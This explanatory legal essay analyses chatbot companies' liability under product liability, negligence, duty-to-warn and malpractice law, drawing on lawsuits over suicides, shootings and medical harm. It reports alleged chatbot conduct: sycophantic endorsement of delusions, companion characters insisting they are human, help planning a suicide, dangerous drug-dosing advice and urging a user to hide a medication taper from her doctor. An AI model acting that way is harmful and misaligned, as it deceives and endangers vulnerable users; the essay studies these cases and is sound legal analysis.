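### What happened to the social media companies

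The ChatGPT cases are in California, where the closest rulings concern social media. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court considered claims that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted children and damaged their mental health. She rejected all the product liability claims, including two that the lawyers had framed as negligent design and negligent failure to warn, but let an ordinary negligence claim go ahead.

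Kuhl saw little resemblance between a platform and a tangible product. A lawnmower has one job, so jurors can decide whether it does that job safely. A grandmother uses a social media app to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business uses it to find customers, so jurors would have no single function to judge it by. The platforms also adapted to each child over time. Kuhl thought it more natural to ask whether the companies had behaved carelessly towards the children than whether they had sold a defective product.

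The same year, a federal judge in northern California instead looked at the disputed functions one at a time and declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product. Conway's ruling in Garcia is closer to this method.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in Judge Kuhl's court found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, who was 20 and said her addiction to social media had begun in childhood. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial began. On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, and the appeals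 appear to be still pending.

The jury based this verdict on negligence, not product liability, although Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, present it as a framework for product liability claims over defective design. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat platform features as products, but acknowledges that the court in Kaley's case was unwilling to do so. The distinction between products and services matters less in India, where consumer law covers both defective products and deficient services. But the law excludes free services, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so it may not help people who use a free chatbot.

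Judge Schulman, who oversees the ChatGPT cases, does not have to follow Kuhl's ruling, but OpenAI has good reason to cite it. ChatGPT's function is even less fixed than Facebook's, since people use it to write code, plan dinner and talk about their marriages. It also tailors its output more closely to each user. However, ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own system, while other users write most of what appears on Facebook, which is why the plaintiffs in Kuhl's court had to avoid complaints about content.

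If Schulman does follow Kuhl, the families can still sue for negligence, and Kaley's verdict shows that a jury may find for them. Kuhl preferred applying an old, flexible rule to stretching a specialised one. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more broadly that general legal principles are usually adequate for new technology without special legislation.

### How a jury would recognise a defect

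If a court treats a chatbot's design as a product, jurors need a test for whether the design is defective. States use different tests, and a plaintiff in California can rely on either of two.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or misused in a way the maker could have foreseen. The test works best when people have clear expectations from everyday experience, for example that a kitchen blender will not explode.

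Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, jurors weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits. They consider whether the company could have used a safer design, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states put the burden on the plaintiff, who must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a specific, practical change that would have reduced the danger.

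The risk-utility test is close to negligence, because under both the jury decides whether a choice was reasonable. So the families would lose less than it first seems if a court called ChatGPT a service rather than a product. In California, they would lose the consumer expectations test, and the burden of proof on whether the design was reasonable would move from OpenAI to them.

A product with a sound design can still be defective if the company failed to warn people about a risk it knew or should have known about. A failure-to-warn claim also requires that a warning could have changed what happened. In Florida, the claim fails if the person never read the warnings that came with the product or already knew the danger. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known about its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not shown a habit of reading warnings,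 but Conway found no rule requiring her to show one.

### Four alleged defects

The features that the families blame raise different problems under the tests.

People expect a chatbot to be friendly, but most probably do not expect it to support a man's belief that his mother is drugging him. Unlike a pleasant tone, agreement with a delusion has almost no value to users. Sycophancy is therefore one of the stronger candidates for a design defect. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the families' lawyers will look for internal records showing that OpenAI knew about the problem and accepted it.

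OpenAI could answer that nobody programmed any particular reply, so there is no faulty part to replace. National Law Review's earlier article quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model "chooses certain words over others". But a plaintiff doesn't have to explain how a model works internally to show that another version behaves better. Her expert can run the same conversations through both versions and count how often each one endorses a delusion.

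An older version of the product may serve as the comparison. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), an article by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that Zane Shamblin's parents blame ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, so the company could evidently detect the problem and reduce it. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would be a poor warning, because users would not learn from it that the model tends to agree with them.

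**Memory.** In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". But a chatbot can give a woman safer advice if it remembers that she has taken alprazolam for two years, and it can connect a worrying message today with one from last week. A jury might accept memory itself but object to how the company used it. If ChatGPT brought up a teenager's private troubles to make him feel understood, but its safety system did not use them, the obvious alternative would be to keep the memory and let the safety system use it. Consumers would expect a feature sold as memory to remember things, though parents might want a warning about what it stores.

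Customers of a companion app want its characters to seem human. An adult who chooses to talk to Daenerys Targaryen expects her to sound like a person. But Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked, and that Sewell was too young to understand that they were not. A reasonable alternative design would have the character admit that it is software whenever someone sincerely wants to know. This would weaken the fantasy a little, and only for users who had begun to doubt it. A small notice saying that everything is fiction is a less convincing warning if the character above it denies being a chatbot.

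Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general suing OpenAI go further, treating both sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. A plaintiff in a product case does not have to prove that intent. But a jury may give human-like features less weight as a benefit to users if those features mainly increased the time people spent on the app.

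The Raines allege that ChatGPT refused outright to provide copyrighted song lyrics or film scripts, yet kept talking when Adam described his plans for suicide. This suggests that OpenAI knew how to build in a firm refusal. But a request for lyrics is usually clear from one message, while suicidal intent may emerge over weeks or be hidden behind a claim to be writing fiction. A mistake over lyrics is also trivial, whereas ending a conversation may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to.

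The Raines have better evidence of an alternative design if they can prove that OpenAI removed a safeguard that used to end these conversations, because a company will struggle to call a feature impractical if it has already used it. The consumer expectations test also favours them, since few people would expect a homework tool to help draft a suicide note. A warning on Adam's screen would probably have achieved little, but a warning to his parents might have helped. The court has not decided any of this, and according to Mondaq's article, courts have not adopted a general theory of what makes an AI system defective.

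### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot contributes to 50 suicides a year among its users. The company could add a safeguard that detects suicidal conversations, ends them and shows a crisis line. This would prevent 40 of the deaths, but it would also cut off 500,000 users who were in no such danger, including novelists, nurses and people grieving for a relative. Some of them were getting support from the conversation, and five would die because it ended. If the chatbot instead refused to discuss suicide methods but kept talking, it would prevent 30 deaths and cause none.

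All the figures in this example are invented.

| Result over one year | No safeguard | End the conversation | Refuse methods, keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides to which the chatbot's replies contribute | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Deaths caused by cutting users off | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Other users interrupted | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost to each interrupted user | $0 | $20 | $4 |
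| Cost of running the safeguard | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total cost | $0 | $15 million | $7 million |

Ending the conversation saves a net 35 lives. If each life counts as $13 million, close to the figure that US transport regulators use, that benefit is worth $455 million and costs $15 million. Refusing to discuss methods saves 30 lives, worth $390 million, and costs $7 million. Either safeguard is clearly better than none, so a jury that accepted these figures would probably find the original design defective. It wouldn't need to decide which safeguard was better.

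The result depends heavily on how many people die because the chatbot cut them off. The example assumes one in 100,000. At one in 50,000, ending the conversation leads to as many deaths as refusing to discuss methods. At one in 12,500, it saves nobody on balance. A company that has never measured this rate cannot be very confident that its design is the safer one, and a family's expert may have no better data.

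Jurors rarely make this kind of calculation. They hear about one person who died, while the 500,000 users the safeguard would have interrupted are not in court. The family must also separately prove causation, meaning that the safeguard would have prevented that particular death.

### Where design ends and advice begins

Conway's distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters write, but much harder to apply to bad advice. When a chatbot tells the woman taking alprazolam that she can stop on Friday, her complaint is about a sentence, just as the mushroom hunters' complaint was about sentences in a book. Yet that sentence results from the company's choices about which training data to use, which kinds of answer to reward, and how thoroughly to test the chatbot on questions about drugs.

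Every reply results from design in this sense, so if that were enough to bring a reply within product liability, Conway's exception for ideas and expression would disappear. But a rule that it is never enough would let a company defend almost any dangerous tendency in its model by calling the results expression.

An earlier California case suggests a middle ground between these positions. A woman lost her sight after taking a drug. The pharmacy's software had shortened the drug's leaflet and left out the most serious warning. The software company argued that information is not a product. In 2014 an appeals court let her claim continue because she was blaming the program that cut the text rather than the text itself. The court did not finally decide that the program was a product, and Kuhl later distinguished the case because that software did a simple job the same way for everyone.

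Courts could apply the same idea to chatbots by looking for a fault that recurs across conversations. A plaintiff would be making a claim about design if she alleged that the model agrees with users who describe delusions, or that it tells long-term users of sedatives to stop abruptly in 3 per cent of tests. A single bad answer that nobody can reproduce would look more like an error in a book. This approach would give companies a reason to test for dangerous patterns, but it would also make cases expensive, because the plaintiff would need an expert and access to the version of the model she had used, which the company might have retired.

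Under such a rule, product liability would suit the suicide and delusion cases better than most cases of wrong medical advice, because the families describe months of similar behaviour by the same model. The woman taking alprazolam has only one answer as evidence. Even if her expert found the same mistake in 3 per cent of tests, OpenAI could argue that the other 97 per cent of answers helped people who had no doctor to ask. If the product claim failed, she would have to sue for negligence, and would first need to show that the company owed her a duty of care.

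## When does a chatbot company owe a duty of care?

A careless company is liable for negligence only if it owed a duty of care to the person it harmed. A judge normally decides whether there was a duty, so a family can lose before a jury hears any evidence. The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) states that legal duties "are not discoverable facts of nature". A judge who finds a duty is deciding that the law should let people recover damages in that type of case, and chatbot cases are a new type.

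### Harming and failing to help

In American law, anyone whose conduct puts others at risk must take reasonable care. But a person who notices a danger ordinarily has no duty to act. A strong swimmer who sees a stranger drowning, for example, has no legal duty to attempt a rescue. The law also doesn't ordinarily require anyone to control another adult or to warn the people that adult threatens.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to shoot his neighbour and it explains how to load the gun. The neighbour's family can argue that the company's product added to the danger. If the man only types that he hates his neighbour and owns a gun, and the chatbot changes the subject, the family can argue only that the company failed to act, so they would need an exception to the rule that there is no duty to rescue.

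In most real cases, the plaintiffs object both to what the chatbot wrote and to the company's failure to intervene. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege that ChatGPT told him about suicide methods and that OpenAI failed to act on his flagged messages. Plaintiffs therefore do better to emphasise what the chatbot wrote, while the company will want to describe the case as a failure to stop somebody else's act.

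### Risks from the company's own product

Californians owe each other ordinary care unless a court finds good reason for an exception. The most important factor is how foreseeable the harm was. The court also considers how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the harm, how blameworthy that conduct was, how much of a burden a duty would impose and whether insurance is available. OpenAI can easily foresee that someone will ask ChatGPT about stopping a sedative and do what it recommends. The publisher of the mushroom guide was not liable for negligence because it had no duty to check its author's facts, but OpenAI's own system writes the answer about the sedative.

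A company can owe a duty of care even if a user injures somebody else. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a Los Angeles radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station had no special relationship with the teenagers, but its broadcasts had created the danger. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne, partly because nobody had urged him on in real time. A chatbot is more like the radio contest in this respect, because it responds to one person as he types.

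Judge Conway let Megan Garcia's negligence claim go ahead on similar reasoning. Florida law imposes a duty on people whose activities create a foreseeable risk, and Garcia alleged that the defendants had created one by releasing Character.AI to the public.

A company can more easily foresee harm to a particular user when its own systems have raised warnings about that user. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) notes an allegation in the Gavalas case that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. If that is true, Google will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen any danger to him.

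### A special relationship

Courts make an exception to the no-rescue rule for certain relationships, such as those between a hospital and its patients or a school and its pupils. Typically, one side depends for protection on the other, which has some control over the danger. The families' lawyers could argue that ChatGPT's relationship with its users fits this description. In a filing attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they say its design can lead users to treat it as they would a therapist or close friend. OpenAI can also change ChatGPT's replies or close a user's account.

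OpenAI has a good answer to this, because ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the same filing. Courts usually limit special relationships to a small group of people, and a judge may hesitate to find one with that many users.

The suicide cases face a further obstacle in California. Kenneth Nally, 24, killed himself in 1979 after counselling from pastors at his church, who knew he had recently attempted suicide. In 1988 the state's supreme court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, because that kind of duty belonged to hospitals and professionals treating a patient. The court also worried that liability would discourage people from offering counselling. OpenAI could cite this case against a claim that ChatGPT should have got Adam Raine to a doctor, but it would help much less against the claim that ChatGPT helped him plan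 his death.

### Promises of protection

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. If they then act carelessly, they are liable when the carelessness increases the danger or when someone is harmed by relying on their help. A company that advertises crisis detection may therefore have to run it with reasonable care.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI companies can alert a parent or a contact the user has chosen. A mother who lets her son use a chatbot because she expects such an alert has relied on it. If the company ran the system carelessly and no alert came, she would have a strong argument that it owed a duty of care.

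Monitoring is a weaker basis for a duty if the victim never knew about it, because the victim cannot have relied on it. Joshua Enneking's case falls somewhere in between. He may have wanted someone to stop him and relied on ChatGPT's answer about when the company would report a user, but his mother would have to prove that.

Under this rule, a company that promises nothing takes on no duty of this kind, so fear of liability could discourage companies from offering any protection.

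### Laws against encouraging suicide

In their claims of negligence per se, the families cite section 401 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. California courts presume that a defendant who broke a law was negligent only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect the kind of person who was harmed.

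The families would have difficulty proving that anyone acted "deliberately". A model cannot commit a crime, so they would probably have to show that the company or someone in it meant to encourage a suicide. Releasing GPT-4o too early, despite warnings, would be reckless at worst, not deliberate. The court in the Ozzy Osbourne case held that section 401 requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide. Some California courts also treat the presumption only as evidence of carelessness, so the families would still have to establish a duty of care on other grounds.

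A human adviser can go to prison for encouraging someone to commit suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter because she urged her boyfriend, by text and telephone, to kill himself. A person who sent Zane Shamblin the messages his parents attribute to ChatGPT might have faced a similar charge. If no one at OpenAI intended those messages, there may be no one to hold accountable under this law, even if his parents win damages on another ground.

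### What Tarasoff requires of therapists

Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help confine him. They took him into custody, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

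Her parents sued the therapists and the police. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court of California allowed the claim against the therapists to continue. The court held that if a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist may have to warn the victim, call the police or take some other step.

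California's legislature later narrowed the rule to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat. The other four recognise no such duty.

### How far the comparison goes

The claim against the campus police failed because the court found no special relationship between them and Poddar, even though they knew about the threat and had held him in custody. OpenAI can argue that knowing about a danger would not by itself create a duty for it either. The families would reply that its chatbot, unlike the police, had spent months talking to users about their feelings.

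OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the same confidentiality as conversations with a therapist. The law professor Ryan Calo points out in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) that this confidentiality does not necessarily apply when harm is pending. A company that wants a therapist's confidentiality would have trouble explaining why it should not also accept a therapist's duty to protect.

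A larger difference is scale. A therapist sees perhaps a few dozen patients and knows them well, while ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. Suppose, using invented figures, that 700 of those users are planning serious violence, and that the company's software detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 dangerous people and about 70,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then cleared 99 per cent of the harmless users and missed nobody dangerous, police would still receive 700 false reports that week alongside 630 real ones.

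Reviewers are unlikely to be that accurate. Professional bodies told the Supreme Court of California in 1976 that even therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. But it was thinking of a clinician warning about a patient he had examined, and unnecessary warnings do considerably more harm when they come from software that scans everyone's conversations.

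Tarasoff doesn't fit suicide well either. A California appeals court decided in 1978 that a psychiatrist had no duty to tell a patient's parents that she might kill herself, although he still owed the patient proper care. Lior sees reasons to extend an AI company's duty to cover self-harm, perhaps by asking adult users to name an emergency contact. In California, that would go further than therapists' duty to warn.

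### The cases about violence against others

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida. State authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about which gun and ammunition to use, and when and where on campus he would find the most victims, PBS reports. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It argues in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

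That argument addresses only part of Joshi's case. Even if OpenAI had no duty to call the police, it could still have a duty of care over its product's responses to a man asking about guns and crowds. Joshi also accuses the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, of negligence. According to CyberScoop, she argues that the foundation was founded on the idea that powerful models need strong guardrails, which is a rather general promise on which to base a duty. No ruling on OpenAI's motion had been reported by early December 2026.

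The lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, put much more weight on OpenAI's failure to notify the police. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then herself. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm representing some of the families, says OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The families allege that a safety team judged the threat credible and specific and urged the company's leaders to notify the police, but the leaders refused and only closed the account. She then opened another account.

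OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account and did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised. According to Lior, the company said the conversations did not show evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, which was its threshold for a report.

These allegations resemble Tarasoff more closely than Joshi's do, because they describe employees who had actually recognised a danger. But in 1980 the California Supreme Court found that a county had no duty to warn anyone about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and who did so within a day of his release. The Tumbler Ridge families may therefore have to show that the conversations pointed to more definite targets. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* reports that court documents also allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories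 for the shooter, which gives the families a claim that does not depend on a duty to warn.

By September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The government of British Columbia then filed its own suit, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The court has not decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care. OpenAI wants the cases tried in British Columbia, where it says the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the cases move there, Canadian judges will probably decide the question of duty.

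In a third dispute, a judge has ordered OpenAI to act, at least temporarily. A woman suing anonymously says ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and generated false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She alleges that OpenAI's software closed his account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human reviewer restored it the next day even though the chats named people he was targeting. She also says the company took no action when she reported him.

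On 13 April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the plaintiff's lawyers the chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already suspended the account five days earlier, so the order added little burden. A temporary order made at an emergency hearing is weak evidence that OpenAI owed the plaintiff a duty of care. But her case for a duty is among the strongest, because she was an identifiable target, she had warned the company herself, and blocking one account required no new surveillance.

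### The privacy cost of reporting users

In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. Cheon and colleagues compare her case with Tumbler Ridge. A company that doesn't report alarming messages may fail to prevent a killing, but reporting them to the police may expose someone who would never have acted on them.

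The people most likely to trigger false alarms include those who most need to talk. If a man believes that confessing a violent thought will bring the police, he may tell no one. Cheon and colleagues also cite researchers who warn that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to police confrontations and unnecessary psychiatric commitment.

Companies already decide whether to report users under rules that users cannot see. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed which specific facts would lead to a report, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. The study covers only published policies, so internal rules may be more careful. Before a company reports a user, Cheon and colleagues would require a serious danger to life or safety, judged on facts or in good faith, and normally an identifiable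 target. They would also require a person to review every case first.

In an article for The Conversation, Lior (2026) similarly suggests a narrow duty to warn that would arise only after a system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case. Such a duty would add relatively little intrusion where employees have already read the conversation, as they allegedly had before Tumbler Ridge. It would not cover a case like the Florida State shooting if nobody at OpenAI had reviewed the gunman's chats.

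The proposal also gives companies a reason to review fewer conversations, because they would have no duty to warn about threats they had never seen. Lior expects courts not to excuse such deliberate ignorance. But courts would then have to decide how much monitoring a reasonable company does, and any minimum would apply to the private conversations of millions of people who have threatened nobody. If the government required the monitoring, users could also argue that the company was searching their conversations on the government's behalf, in violation of the Fourth Amendment.

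## Can malpractice law apply to advice no professional gave?

Once a judge finds that a company owed a user a duty of care, the court must decide how much care was enough. Courts compare a doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done. No doctor takes part when someone asks ChatGPT about a drug, so it is unclear whose conduct a court should use for comparison. In 2026 OpenAI faced three suits in San Francisco over medical advice, and none appears to include a malpractice claim.

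### The overdose, the blood clots and the epilepsy drug

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax (alprazolam) and kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer Sam's questions about drugs, but that a later model, GPT-4o, helped him choose drugs and suggested increasingly dangerous amounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

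Hours before he died, Sam asked ChatGPT whether Xanax would ease the nausea he felt after taking kratom. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the lawyer Matthew Bergman says ChatGPT recommended the mixture without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". In published excerpts from the chat, ChatGPT calls the combination dangerous, then recommends 0.25 to 0.5 milligrams of Xanax if his symptoms are intense. Both accounts could be accurate, because giving a dose after the warning may suggest that the dose is safe.

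Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, had seen several doctors about gut and pelvic problems and felt dismissed. In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. It allegedly advised him to stay in his recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had had eight to ten more. He nearly died of blood clots in both lungs on 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT described a tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

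Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day for epilepsy. In November 2025 Amazon told her it was cutting her job. She needed a new employer quickly to stay in the United States, and worried that the drug was making her less fluent in interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a daily schedule that cut her dose to zero in about 25 days, according to *华人女工程师停用癫痫药后死亡 家属起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT指导减药* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

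They also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the taper at a medical appointment on 29 January 2026. The doctor ordered a test of the drug level in her blood, but she declined it, and ChatGPT endorsed her decision. She died about two weeks later. The medical examiner found sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her blood contained a fifth of the drug's therapeutic level. Her parents sued on 27 October.

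| Suit | Alleged harm | Reported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Turner-Scott v. OpenAI, May 2026 | Fatal overdose | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, unfair competition, implying a medical licence |
| Winters v. OpenAI, July 2026 | Near-fatal blood clots | Defective design and failure to warn (each as strict liability and as negligence), negligence per se under licensing laws, unfair competition, invasion of privacy, negligent undertaking by Altman |
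| Suit by Bowen Wan's parents, October 2026 | Death from epilepsy | Negligence, defective design, wrongful death |

Wan's parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Winters's suit accuses Altman of personally taking over safety work before GPT-4o's launch and rushing it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the suit is now part of the coordinated ChatGPT proceeding.

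OpenAI has said in response to all three suits that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. It also said in response to Winters's suit that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

### What a malpractice claim requires

A patient who sues for malpractice must normally show that she had a professional relationship with the doctor, which begins when he agrees to treat her. A surgeon who discusses a stranger's knee at a party has usually not agreed to treat the stranger. No doctor agreed to treat Winters or Wan through ChatGPT. Winters can still point to exchanges that look like treatment, since ChatGPT asked about his test results and offered to build a plan around his symptoms. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The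 Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), far more contact than a neurologist could offer.

Some courts do not require an agreement. In 2019 Minnesota's supreme court let a family sue a hospital doctor over the death of a relative he had never met. A nurse practitioner had phoned him about admitting the woman, and he had allegedly said she did not need to be in hospital. She died a few days later. The court held that a duty could exist because the doctor should have foreseen that the nurse practitioner would rely on his answer. OpenAI can likewise foresee that users will rely on its chatbot's answers. However, the Minnesota doctor belonged to a profession, so the court already had a standard for judging him.

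That standard depends on the specialty, so a jury compares a neurologist with competent neurologists. ChatGPT has no specialty, and Wan used it for career advice and companionship as well as for her epilepsy. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon conclude that medical malpractice standards do not apply to algorithms without professional licensing. They add that no court has yet set out what a reasonable AI system would do.

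A malpractice claim needs expert evidence, which could be easier to give about a chatbot than about a doctor because a chat log preserves the exact words. Patients and doctors often disagree about what the doctor said. A neurologist could read Wan's log and tell the jury what he would have told her.

But a chat log can make poor advice look competent if the patient left something out, because part of a doctor's job is to ask about what is missing. ArentFox Schiff describes an Oxford study of more than 1,200 people working through medical scenarios. Chatbots made the correct diagnosis 94 per cent of the time when researchers gave them all the details. People using the chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, largely because they omitted symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them. The study tested several models, including GPT-4o, which features in all three suits.

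The Next Web reports that Winters's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. Bergman, who also represents Winters, says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that a physician who gave this advice would be guilty of malpractice. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of falling below the standard of "a reasonably prudent technology company".

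Plaintiffs in California have a financial reason to avoid malpractice claims. Since 1975 the state has capped what a patient or family can recover from a licensed health care provider for pain, grief and other non-financial losses. In 2026 the cap for a death is $650,000. The cap does not protect OpenAI, which holds no medical licence, but the company might ask for the same protection if a court treated ChatGPT's replies as medical care.

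### Four standards for the tapering schedule

Assuming Wan's parents can prove everything they allege, a court could measure the advice she received against what a competent clinician, a pharmacist, a careful AI developer or the best available model would have done.

Their case is strong if ChatGPT is judged against a **reasonable clinician**. The US label for lamotrigine recommends taking at least two weeks to stop it, so the 25 days may not be the problem. But the label assumes someone has decided, for good medical reasons, that the patient should stop. A competent neurologist would have asked about Wan's seizures and considered another drug. When she described confusion and memory gaps, a competent neurologist would have suspected seizures, but ChatGPT's replies attributed these symptoms to her brain readjusting. No competent doctor would advise a patient to hide a change of dose from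 another doctor.

If the comparison is with a **reasonable AI developer**, jurors would examine what OpenAI did before and after releasing GPT-4o. They would ask whether it tested requests to stop epilepsy drugs and what it did about safeguards that weaken in long conversations, a problem the company has acknowledged. A terrible answer would not prove carelessness, since careful testing still misses some errors. The parents would need OpenAI's internal records and an engineer to interpret them.

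Winters argues that a reasonable company would have built "hard stops" into conversations about medical care. Even if OpenAI showed that its competitors had none either, that would not be a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible after the barges they were towing sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, and the court found this careless even though radios were not yet standard in the industry.

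Comparing GPT-4o with the **best available model** would be simpler, because an expert could run Wan's messages through several models, much as in a design-defect case. In August 2025, three months before Wan lost her job, OpenAI released GPT-5 and promoted it as its best model for health questions. If GPT-5 would have sent her back to her neurologist, her parents could ask why OpenAI still offered her GPT-4o. Winters and Sam's parents would have to compare GPT-4o with other models, because GPT-5 did not exist when the harm occurred.

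This test has strange results. No company has been careless under it if every model gives the same bad advice. If one model improves, all its competitors fall below the standard at once. Replaying weeks of conversation is also hard, because each of Wan's messages depended on the reply before it.

A pharmacist owes a narrower duty than a doctor. Courts traditionally required pharmacists to do little more than fill prescriptions correctly, but some now require more. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and related painkillers, and Wal-Mart had this on record. When she brought in a prescription for one of them, the pharmacy's computer flagged it, but the pharmacist overrode the alert and she had an allergic reaction. In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that knows a patient is allergic to a prescribed drug must warn the patient or telephone the doctor, which the court considered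 a minimal burden.

Courts elsewhere have added to this duty. Indiana's supreme court held in 1994 that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug if the customer is using it up unreasonably fast. A Massachusetts pharmacy was held liable in 2002 for omitting an important side effect from a list it had chosen to give a customer. The reasoning in the Massachusetts case would help Sam's parents, since ChatGPT's warning was incomplete even on the version of events less favourable to them.

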